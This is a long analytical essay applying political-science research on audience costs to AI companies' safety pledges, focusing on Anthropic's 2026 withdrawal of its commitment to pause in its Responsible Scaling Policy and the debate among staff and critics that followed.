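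Everyone in this comparison changed position, so it measures how much moral language adds to the penalty, but not the penalty for changing position itself. Kreps and her colleagues conclude that "moral talk is not cheap." Moral language ties a leader's hands, much as specific wording did in Trager and Vavreck's experiments on threats.

Winning people over to the new position does not remove the penalty either. Participants who agreed with the member's new view still considered the member hypocritical, though slightly less so than other participants did. In the terms used for leaders and threats, agreement removes the substance cost but leaves most of the inconsistency cost.

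People who take moral stands usually sound certain, and that certainty, rather than morality itself, may be why audiences judge them harshly for backing down. The psychologist Jacob Teeny and colleagues studied people who act against their own stated views. They found that the more certain someone sounds, the more a contradiction surprises others and the more hypocritical that person seems, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school. If certainty is what matters, abandoning a confident technical forecast could hurt a reputation as much as abandoning a moral principle, and revising a moral commitment that admitted some doubt would hurt it less. That doubt would also give others less reason to rely on the commitment.

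### Which reasons help

In the foreign-policy experiments, new information could remove the penalty for backing down. Research on changes of position suggests that the kind of reason matters. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the moral leaders in Kreps's experiments did not lose support or seem less effective if they had changed position because of a transformative experience or outside forces beyond their control. In Fradera's example, the leader had spent time with a prisoner on death row, and participants thought this leader more courageous but still hypocritical. Giving a practical reason for abandoning a moral position made matters worse.

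That distinction is hard to apply to an organization. Suppose a company promises on moral grounds to take an expensive precaution, then drops it because its competitors have not followed. The company can say that competition was an outside force that left it no choice, while its critics can say it gave up a principle for money. Kreps's results suggest that the penalty depends heavily on which description the audience accepts.

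Joshua Robison distinguishes two ways an explanation can help a politician who changes position. It can reduce the substance cost by persuading people that the new position is right, or reduce the inconsistency cost by persuading them that the politician had honest motives for adopting it. An organization could therefore convince its supporters that it had acted in good faith and still lose those who thought the new policy was wrong.

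In an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Teeny advises people who are about to contradict themselves to describe the arguments that persuaded them, or to present themselves as people who change their minds when given good arguments. This should make the contradiction less surprising. An organization could do the same by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to revise a policy. None of these experiments tested such an announcement, and making one would probably make the policy less binding from the start.

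### Companies that break their own standards

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) ran three studies of how consumers react when a company's conduct contradicts its statements about social responsibility, varying which came first. Consumers saw more hypocrisy when the company stated its standards and then broke them than when the statement followed the bad conduct. The perceived hypocrisy lowered their opinion of the company's social responsibility, which in turn lowered their opinion of the company.

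Consumers seem to object more when a company breaks a promise than when it makes one after the conduct that contradicts it, although its words and conduct conflict in both cases. Contradictory statements increased perceived hypocrisy in either order, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that they can be counterproductive. As the theory of audience costs implies, a company that expects to fall short may do better to say nothing.

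In the second study, companies could reduce the risk of speaking first by changing how abstractly they worded their policy. In the third, Wagner and colleagues tried inoculation, which means exposing people to a mild form of a criticism before they meet it in full. Inoculation reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the statement or the conduct came first. It is similar to Teeny's advice because both give the audience some warning.

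Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, found that deception and mere inconsistency each separately lead people to see a company as hypocritical. A company that made a pledge sincerely and later broke it could therefore still seem hypocritical.

A company may suffer less if it openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it. Vaughan-Johnston (2023) cites research by Laurent and Clark in which people saw only modest hypocrisy in someone who expressed two conflicting attitudes, and much more in someone whose behavior conflicted with an attitude. Openly withdrawing a pledge resembles expressing a conflicting attitude, while quietly ignoring one still on the company's website resembles acting against an attitude. But the research was about individuals, and an open withdrawal also tells people about a change they might otherwise have missed.

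A company that breaks a moral pledge may need to worry more about its employees than about consumers. *Pretension of Morality* compared consumers with retail employees. The employees felt that they shared more of the values in a company's moral pledges, and they reacted more negatively when the company failed to follow through. Breaking a pledge that helps a company attract committed staff may therefore provoke an especially negative reaction from them.

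## Which audiences can punish an AI organization, and for what

A president who backs down answers mainly to one electorate, but an AI company or advocacy group answers to several audiences, which see different things and can respond in different ways. An audience can impose an audience cost only if it notices the reversal, objects to the reversal itself and not just to the new policy, and is able to act. The table gives rough judgments, some based on evidence and others only on what each audience stands to gain or lose.

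| Audience | Notices a reversal? | Minds it apart from the policy? | Can punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | large funders usually, small donors often not | yes, if they gave because of the promise | strongly, if they supply much of the budget |
| Investors | yes, if it affects revenue or legal risk | little, unless the brand depends on trust | strongly, but they may welcome the reversal |
| Staff and recruits | yes, often before anyone else | often, if the promise drew them to the job | strongly, if many act together |
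| Allied groups | yes | yes, if they vouched for the organization | moderately, by withdrawing support |
| Critics | yes, because they look for it | hard to tell, since many already opposed the organization | only by alerting others |
| Customers | rarely, unless the product changes | little | large buyers can, individuals barely |
| Regulators | increasingly | only if the law makes the promise binding | strongly where they have legal powers, otherwise hardly |

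### Whether anyone notices

Beginning in July 2023, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, based on what it had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

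A zero meant the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some of those companies may have kept their promise without telling anyone. Outsiders could not distinguish them from companies that had done nothing. Wang and colleagues also found much of the wording too vague to establish what counted as keeping a commitment, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance.

Companies' written safety policies are easier to check, because a reader can compare the old version with the new one, but most readers rely on the company's own account of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that where companies had published an account of a revision, they failed to fully identify 64% of the material changes. For about half of those changes, they mentioned the general kind of commitment involved but not what had happened to it, and they did not mention the rest at all.

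Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. These changes went unidentified more often than changes that strengthened a commitment (70% versus 52%). Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly as AI doubling the pace of progress relative to 2020–2024. It removed the doubling figure in a revision that it said "sharpened" its capability levels.

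The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the models' labels often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The main pattern held when other models recoded the data. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write such accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

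Critics can compare a company's current policies with its earlier ones and report the changes to other audiences. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies didn't announce. But critics have little power of their own, and other audiences may discount complaints from a company's longtime opponents. Gooch's experiment on politicians found that criticizing a changed position could backfire.

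### Who minds, and who can act

Staff are probably the audience most likely to impose an audience cost on a company. They know what it promised, many could find other jobs, and the research on retail employees suggests that they take broken moral pledges harder than consumers do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after what Axios (2023) called "massive employee pushback". The episode is good evidence that staff can overturn a decision when they act together. But they acted to restore a chief executive, so we can infer little about whether they would do the same to defend a safety commitment.

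Individual resignations are also hard to interpret. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*. Someone could object to what the companies are doing even if the companies had never promised anything. Resignations would be easier to interpret if staff said beforehand which broken promise would make them leave. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly asks Anthropic's employees to name in advance the evidence that would make them quit. If many of them answered publicly, the company's leaders and everyone else would know the penalty beforehand.

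Investors have more power than staff but less reason to object to a reversal. Anthropic, which filed to go public in 2026, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Directors therefore have some legal protection if they keep an expensive promise, but the duty, as Axios describes it, does not bind them to any particular promise. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says safety is central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit revenue. An investor who follows this advice might punish the company for keeping a promise as well as for a scandal over breaking one.

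Large customers can act quickly, though often for their own reasons. In August 2026 the newsletter The Signal reported that Anthropic had given in to business customers and reversed its policy on retaining their data, a day after OpenAI had reaffirmed that it would not keep such data. Individual users rarely investigate a company's safety practices. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models users deciding how closely to monitor AI developers, concludes that safe systems will remain widely used only if monitoring takes few resources and the sanctions for unsafe conduct are credible. Most individuals can neither monitor a developer easily nor threaten it with credible sanctions.

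Advocacy groups depend more on donors and allies. A donor who leaves because the group now supports a law the donor dislikes imposes a substance cost, because that donor would also have left a group that had always supported the law. Allies have more reason to object to the inconsistency itself. If a group persuades them to sign a public demand and then abandons it, they look foolish even if the group's new position is better.

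Regulators have the greatest powers, but mostly lack the authority to enforce a company's own promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a materially changed policy and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to send regulators each update within five business days. Both rules make a reversal easier to notice but still allow it.

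### Attempts to apply the theory to AI

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if it fails to keep its word. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, although the report covers all four of Quek's signalling mechanisms. An AI company's public commitment to test its models would tie its hands, while money it had already spent on testing facilities would be a sunk cost.

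CSET compared Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released a similarly capable product, and CSET argued that the lost revenue made the company's commitment to safety more credible. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model. Researchers thought well of the card, but it was less valuable as a signal because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a race. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews.

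Neither company in this comparison broke a promise and suffered for it. Anthropic made a sacrifice when it chose caution, so the signal did not depend on anyone punishing the company later. The same applies to its decision in April 2026, described in DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Such decisions may reveal what a company's leaders care about, but they do not show that the leaders would suffer for changing course.

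Outsiders also have to judge how costly a signal was. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how easily a company could send a given signal without behaving well. A statement of ethical principles is easy to issue, so it reveals little unless companies that issue one do behave differently. A signal costly enough to prove good intentions might put a company at a serious competitive disadvantage. Different audiences can also interpret the same signal differently, and a company cannot choose which of its actions they will treat as revealing.

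The fullest discussion of audience costs concerns a government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt a public promise would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer care.

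Two of their arguments also apply to companies. First, the reward for breaking a promise may grow faster than the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose 20 in reputation whenever it abandoned a safeguard, but would gain 5 by doing so today and 50 once its models are more powerful. It would keep the safeguard now and abandon it later, when the safeguard matters most. Second, the people making decisions change, and so do their aims. A promise that reveals the intentions of a company's founders is weaker evidence about their successors, or about the founders after the company has gone public.

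Patell and Guest still expect audience costs to have some effect, and suggest adding material ones. For example, a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. A company could do the same, and the penalty would then apply even if nobody was angry.

### Whether business interests would win anyway

An early objection is that companies would face little penalty. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investors and suppliers of computing power have so much leverage over AI companies that profit will decide what they do, and that a safety policy will last only as long as the leadership finds it convenient. It adds that public or political pressure probably would not enforce such policies, since Meta had none and seemed to face no serious scrutiny or loss of business.

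The example of Meta is weaker than it looks because Meta had not published a policy at that point, so it had no promise to break. Its experience suggests that staying silent brought little penalty, but companies that publish a policy and then abandon it could still face a large one. If anything, the example gives a cautious company a reason not to make promises.

The argument about money is stronger, and it has gained force since 2024. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argue that investment this large is a bet on speed. Delay is expensive even without such contracts. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that companies must earn back the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and every week of delay shortens that period.

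A company that drops a published policy may still face an audience cost. It may look untrustworthy to regulators and business partners, and it may face legal claims if it used the policy to attract customers or investors. It may also have built teams and procedures around the policy that are awkward to dismantle. These deterrents could decide a close case, such as whether to spend another two weeks on testing, but they are much less likely to hold a company to a long pause while its competitors continue.

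### Where the analogy weakens

Most AI commitments are promises, whereas Fearon's theory is about threats. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, because the rival gives way. An if-then commitment takes effect once a model reaches the stated capability, even if outsiders believed it. The company must then pay for the safeguards or the pause, or break its word. To deter that, the penalty must outweigh the whole expense of complying.

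A pledge to pause is also a promise not to act, so a company that breaks it is backing in. Survey respondents punished backing in less than backing out, or not at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make reassurances credible. Still, the best-supported finding about audience costs concerns empty threats, which AI organizations rarely make.

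Often there is also no opponent. Kennedy's warning was meant to change what Khrushchev did, while a company that promises to test its models wants regulators, recruits or competitors to rely on that promise. Competitors most resemble the opponent in the crisis models, because one company might slow down if it believed that the others would. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, suggests that where a precaution works only if everyone takes it, each company should promise to take it once it has assurance that the others will. Such a promise protects a company from being the only one to slow down, but the company may never get that assurance and so never have to take the precaution.

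In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In August a federal judge ordered the government to rescind the label, The Signal (2026) reported. The government was the audience with the most power, and it was punishing Anthropic for not backing down. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a ban on military work might repel some investors and attract others.

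An election combines voters' conflicting views about a war into one result, but nothing does this for the audiences of an AI company. A reversal that staff see as a betrayal may be one that a government or a large customer has been demanding for months. This makes the penalty hard for outsiders to predict, and it lets the company's leaders choose, to some extent, which audience to disappoint.

Finally, a few funders may matter more than any public. Suppose an advocacy group gets 60% of its budget from one foundation and 40% from 2,000 small donors. Losing a quarter of the small donors over a reversal would cut its budget by about 10%, while losing the foundation would cut it by 60%. Such a group resembles the authoritarian rulers in Weeks's study, who depend on a small circle of powerful supporters.

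If a group has one main funder, that funder can also release it from a commitment in private, like the single bettor in Schelling's house example. The group can explain why it changed its mind and ask for the funder's approval before announcing anything. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the group's public commitments.

### How the penalty blocks learning

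An illustration with invented figures shows what the penalty does to an organization that is unsure whether its stance is right. Keeping a wrong stance costs it 10, dropping a right one also costs 10, and any reversal costs a further a in reputation. If p is the organization's probability that its stance is wrong, the expected costs are

keeping the stance: 10p

reversing it: 10(1 − p) + a

Reversing is cheaper only if

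p > (10 + a)/20

Suppose the organization starts out 80% confident in its stance, so p, the probability that the stance is wrong, is 0.2. New studies then arrive one at a time, each with a result three times as likely if the stance is wrong as if it is right. After one study p rises to 0.43, after two to 0.69, after three to 0.87 and after four to 0.95.

| Reputational cost of reversing (a) | How sure the organization must be that it is wrong | Studies needed before it reverses |
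|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 50% | 2 |
| 4 | above 70% | 3 |
| 8 | above 90% | 4 |
| 10 or more | no probability is high enough | it never reverses |

When a = 4, the organization keeps its stance after the second study even though it now thinks the stance is probably wrong. When a is 10 or more, it has no reason to pay for the studies, since no result would change what it does. If its leaders exaggerate their supporters' reactions as much as the people in Spelman's experiments did, they may act as if a were 8 when it is 4.

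The same penalty lets others rely on a promise. Suppose a safeguard is right, and dropping it would save the company 5 units but do 10 units of harm, only 2 of them to the company. Without a penalty, the company gains 3 by breaking its word, so nobody should believe its promise. With a penalty of a = 4, it would lose 1, so it keeps the safeguard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps parties who distrust each other to cooperate but can also create new risks.

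An organization can limit the damage by binding itself only where others need to rely on it. AI Lab Watch advises companies to explain their plans for various situations but to keep these plans distinct from binding commitments. A company can then revise a plan with little penalty, though outsiders should also expect less from it. The blog Cold Takes recommends that AI companies prepare employees and investors for difficult decisions.

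Audiences could also punish a reversal less when good public evidence supports it. If the penalty were 4 for an unexplained reversal but only 1 for one backed by such evidence, the organization in the illustration would need to be just 55% sure it had made a mistake. It would reverse after two studies, as it would with no penalty, and the penalties would still deter a company that wanted to save 5 by dropping a sound safeguard. For this to work, audiences need someone they trust to judge the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to companies' non-public information verify their claims about safety and security. Those auditors could also judge whether the evidence justified a change of policy.

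## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This is the best-documented reversal by an AI organization. Anthropic has published the successive versions of the policy, the person who led the revision defended it at length, and employees publicly argued with critics about what the old promise had meant.

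### From a promise to a recommendation

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how much damage they could do, and listed the safeguards that each level required. Its own models were then at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a model's level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

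The policy made an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state's reckless AI program was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes, but Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental. Anthropic also advertised the commitment to pause, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government.

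Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that version 2.0 was more flexible but kept the central commitment. The policy itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still promised to pause training if a model needed security measures that were not yet in place. But a footnote widened the exception for cases where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in such a case, because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic had rejected a similar excuse a year earlier.

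Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards on the first list and moved the most demanding future safeguards to the second, explaining that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also promised two new kinds of document: a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals, and Risk Reports, published every three to six months, on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them.

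| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | whenever it lacked the safeguards for a model's level | an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | until it had the required safeguards or equally good interim ones | a competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | if it had a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if all competitors with such models could show that they were safe | no general promise, so none needed |
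| 3.4 (July 2026) | as in 3.0, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | as in 3.0 |

The remaining promises leave a large gap. Version 3.0 defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic had such a model, and one careful and one careless competitor were close behind, neither promise would require Anthropic to delay. Yet Anthropic gives a close race against careless competitors as its reason for the change.

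By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Anthropic had added the sentence about strongly considering a pause in April, and called that revision mostly a clarification. That sentence is hard to violate because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it. Another revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions.

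### Embarrassment as a tool

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned against safety regulation, and one company acting alone probably could not meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

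Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version of the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. His personal defense of the change goes further than the company's.

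Karnofsky says he wanted AI companies to announce a standard, publicly associate it with safety, and then work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. He also hoped that legislators would copy practices that companies had already tried, and that testing would bring more agreement about the risks. A pause by one company, he says, was never his main hope. His other aims did not require anyone to believe that a company would really pause.

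He thinks the risk of embarrassment worked at ASL-3. Anthropic had promised to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That required building filters into its products, keeping the filters cheap to run, and dealing with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and the published goal gave those in charge a reason to insist on the work. Later, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

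This is unusually direct testimony that the prospect of public embarrassment changed what an AI company did. Karnofsky has a stake in the policy's reputation, but he is unsure whether these particular safeguards were worth the effort. He also thinks the same pressure may have led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its models and give less attention to more ordinary security.

Staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. He expected competitors to take advantage of a pause and policymakers to dismiss it as a false alarm. Nine months after applying the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that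 the risk they addressed was high. Karnofsky also thought that a leading company could argue more persuasively for a general slowdown than one that had already dropped out. He concedes that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough to make a binding promise.

### Pressure on the risk assessments

Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that the commitment could bias Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, so his account is only evidence that the temptation existed.

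An if-then commitment creates this temptation because the company that would have to pause also decides whether the condition has been met. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has crossed a threshold and the company would lose 50 by pausing. It could instead withdraw the pledge openly and incur an audience cost of *a*, or deny that the model had crossed the threshold and lose 100 if outsiders found out.

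| Audience cost of open withdrawal (a) | Chance that outsiders detect a false denial | Expected cost of denial | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 30 | withdraw the pledge |
| 40 | 30% | 30 | deny |
| 60 | 30% | 30 | deny |
| 40 | 60% | 60 | withdraw the pledge |
| 60 | 60% | 60 | pause |

When outsiders are unlikely to detect a false denial, a larger audience cost makes the company lie instead of withdrawing its promise. The cost produces a pause only when outsiders can check the assessment, so they have reason to demand independent review before stricter pledges. Version 3.0 also reduces the temptation to lie, but it does so by removing the pause that a report of high risk was supposed to trigger.

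### Promises that became untouchable

Karnofsky had thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt that Anthropic would revise heavily. He was frustrated that many people regarded any loosening as dishonorable in itself, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy if he had foreseen this. In his view, such reactions make people afraid to make mistakes or admit them, and reluctant to change things that aren't working. He would like critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is either bad or harmless.

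He also denies that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. If he is right about the old policy, the company spent that year working toward targets that one of its main safety officials thought were mistaken. Some of the delay was surely ordinary drafting and persuasion, so the year is at most a rough indication of how hard the policy was to change.

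Karnofsky thought it would have been worse for Anthropic to wait until it needed the escape clause, because if a company drops a commitment just as it becomes hard to keep, competitors learn to do the same. Until then, staff would also have had two incompatible plans, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low.

### Punishing a change that critics accept

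Several prominent critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he added that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Habryka with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz thought that essentially nobody, including people who want Anthropic to pause, was asking it to pause senselessly just because it had promised to.

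This reaction is close to a pure inconsistency cost, and Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of one in international crises. Habryka and Mowshowitz opposed keeping the promise just because Anthropic had made it, but they still wanted Anthropic to face consequences for breaking it. The match isn't perfect, because Habryka has other reasons for wanting Anthropic to stop developing more capable models, and because the reaction came from a few writers rather than a broad public.

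Their reason for punishing the company is that the penalty gave the promise its force. As Mowshowitz put it, the enforcement mechanism was that people would get mad if Anthropic broke the commitments. If audiences forgive every change that improves a policy, and the company is the first to judge what counts as an improvement, then the company has promised only to do what it thinks best. Citizens in Ashworth and Ramsay's model likewise do better by sticking to a penalty, even though they gain nothing from imposing it afterwards.

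Mowshowitz wanted the penalty to depend on the kind of reversal. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, and thought that breaking a commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. In the table above, a small penalty for early, open withdrawal and a large one for concealment would favor honesty. These penalties would also address part of Karnofsky's complaint, because a company could admit a mistake with only a small penalty. But a company that expected leniency would have less reason to be careful about what it promised.

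Karnofsky's own plan also depends on a penalty. He hopes Anthropic will meet its Roadmap goals because missing them would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will make anyone afraid enough of looking bad. If critics stopped holding changes against Anthropic, as Karnofsky would like, the company would also have less reason to meet the Roadmap goals. The two disagree mainly about whether a change should count against a company before anyone has examined the reasons for it.

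### Who had relied on the promise

A broken promise does more harm if people made decisions because of it. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

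Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied to him in detail and conceded that in 2023 and 2024 much of the policy's text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified. He thought this showed poor judgment, including his own, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He would not discuss fundraising, except to point out that one early investment round came well before the policy.

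Thomas disagreed about regulation. He thought Anthropic had hoped to show that if-then commitments worked so that governments would write them into law. They worked less well than expected, partly because nobody could specify sensible thresholds years in advance. He considered it a partial success that a company discovered this through a voluntary policy, before a law made the mistake harder to undo.

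Other Anthropic staff conceded less. Sam Bowman wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims that people had relied on the commitment, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans based on those promises.

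The sharpest dispute was over remarks by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He had once answered a critic who complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, saying that the conditions were "very clear" and that such criticism was lazy. After Anthropic changed the policy, he maintained that he had said only what the conditions were, not that they would never change. Habryka thought that distinction missed the point, because a company that can change the conditions has not committed to pausing when they are met. Thomas thought the quotation was a poor example of a real problem.

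The testimony from both sides supports the claim that some people relied on the promise. It doesn't show how many did, or how many would have chosen differently if Anthropic had said from the start that it might rewrite the policy.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund changed their minds about version 3.0. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably dangerous models. Under the old policy, releasing such models would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a risk is too high but justifies going ahead.

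Williams and Freund became more positive about the withdrawal after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its models. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

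Williams and Freund suggest smaller promises that Anthropic could have kept, such as a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the Roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve any release above a certain level of capability. These promises would be easy enough to keep that breaking them would be hard to excuse, and outsiders could check them if the company published the figures. Williams and Freund also point out that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

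They judged Anthropic relatively mildly partly because they had never thought it was likely to pause, so withdrawing the promise could not lower their trust much. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much harsher critic, likewise wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. The people who had believed Anthropic should therefore lose the most trust in it, and they are the people whose support a safety-minded company most needs.

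### The vaguer promise about the frontier

Anthropic had faced a similar accusation before. In its early years, many people in AI safety believed it would not push the capability frontier by releasing models more powerful than any others. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company had committed to this, and using the commitment to justify working there. By the spring of 2026, Mowshowitz judged Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code to be very clearly at the frontier.

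| | Pausing when safeguards fall short | Not pushing the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Where people heard it | in a published policy and from employees | mostly in private conversations |
| What would count as a breach | training or releasing a model without the listed safeguards | unclear, since "pushing" the frontier could mean several things |
| How Anthropic departed from it | a dated revision with published reasons | gradually, through better models |
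| The company's defense | the policy always allowed revisions | it never made such a promise |

Habryka drew the same contrast, saying that the evidence for a commitment about the frontier was largely private and ambiguous to outsiders, while there were "great receipts" for the commitment to pause. Mowshowitz conceded that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but argued that it knew what people believed and did nothing to correct them.

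Theories of audience costs suggest that a vague statement should be easy to abandon but persuade fewer people. Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier fits the first prediction, since the company could deny having made the promise. It may not fit the second, because Thomas thought this talk had mattered significantly more for recruitment than the scaling policy had. If he is right, the vaguer commitment brought the company more support while constraining it less. Recruits may have filled in the details themselves, or trusted friends at the company more than they trusted a policy document. However, this is only one employee's recollection.

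The vague promise hurt Anthropic because it made the later reversal look like part of a pattern. Bloom said he had first heard that Anthropic would not push the frontier, then that its safety rested on the scaling policy, and that the policy had now given way too. Guisinger and Smith similarly argue that governments keep their word to protect a clean record. Anthropic could deny the first promise, but people who remembered it still discounted the next one.

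### What the change cost Anthropic

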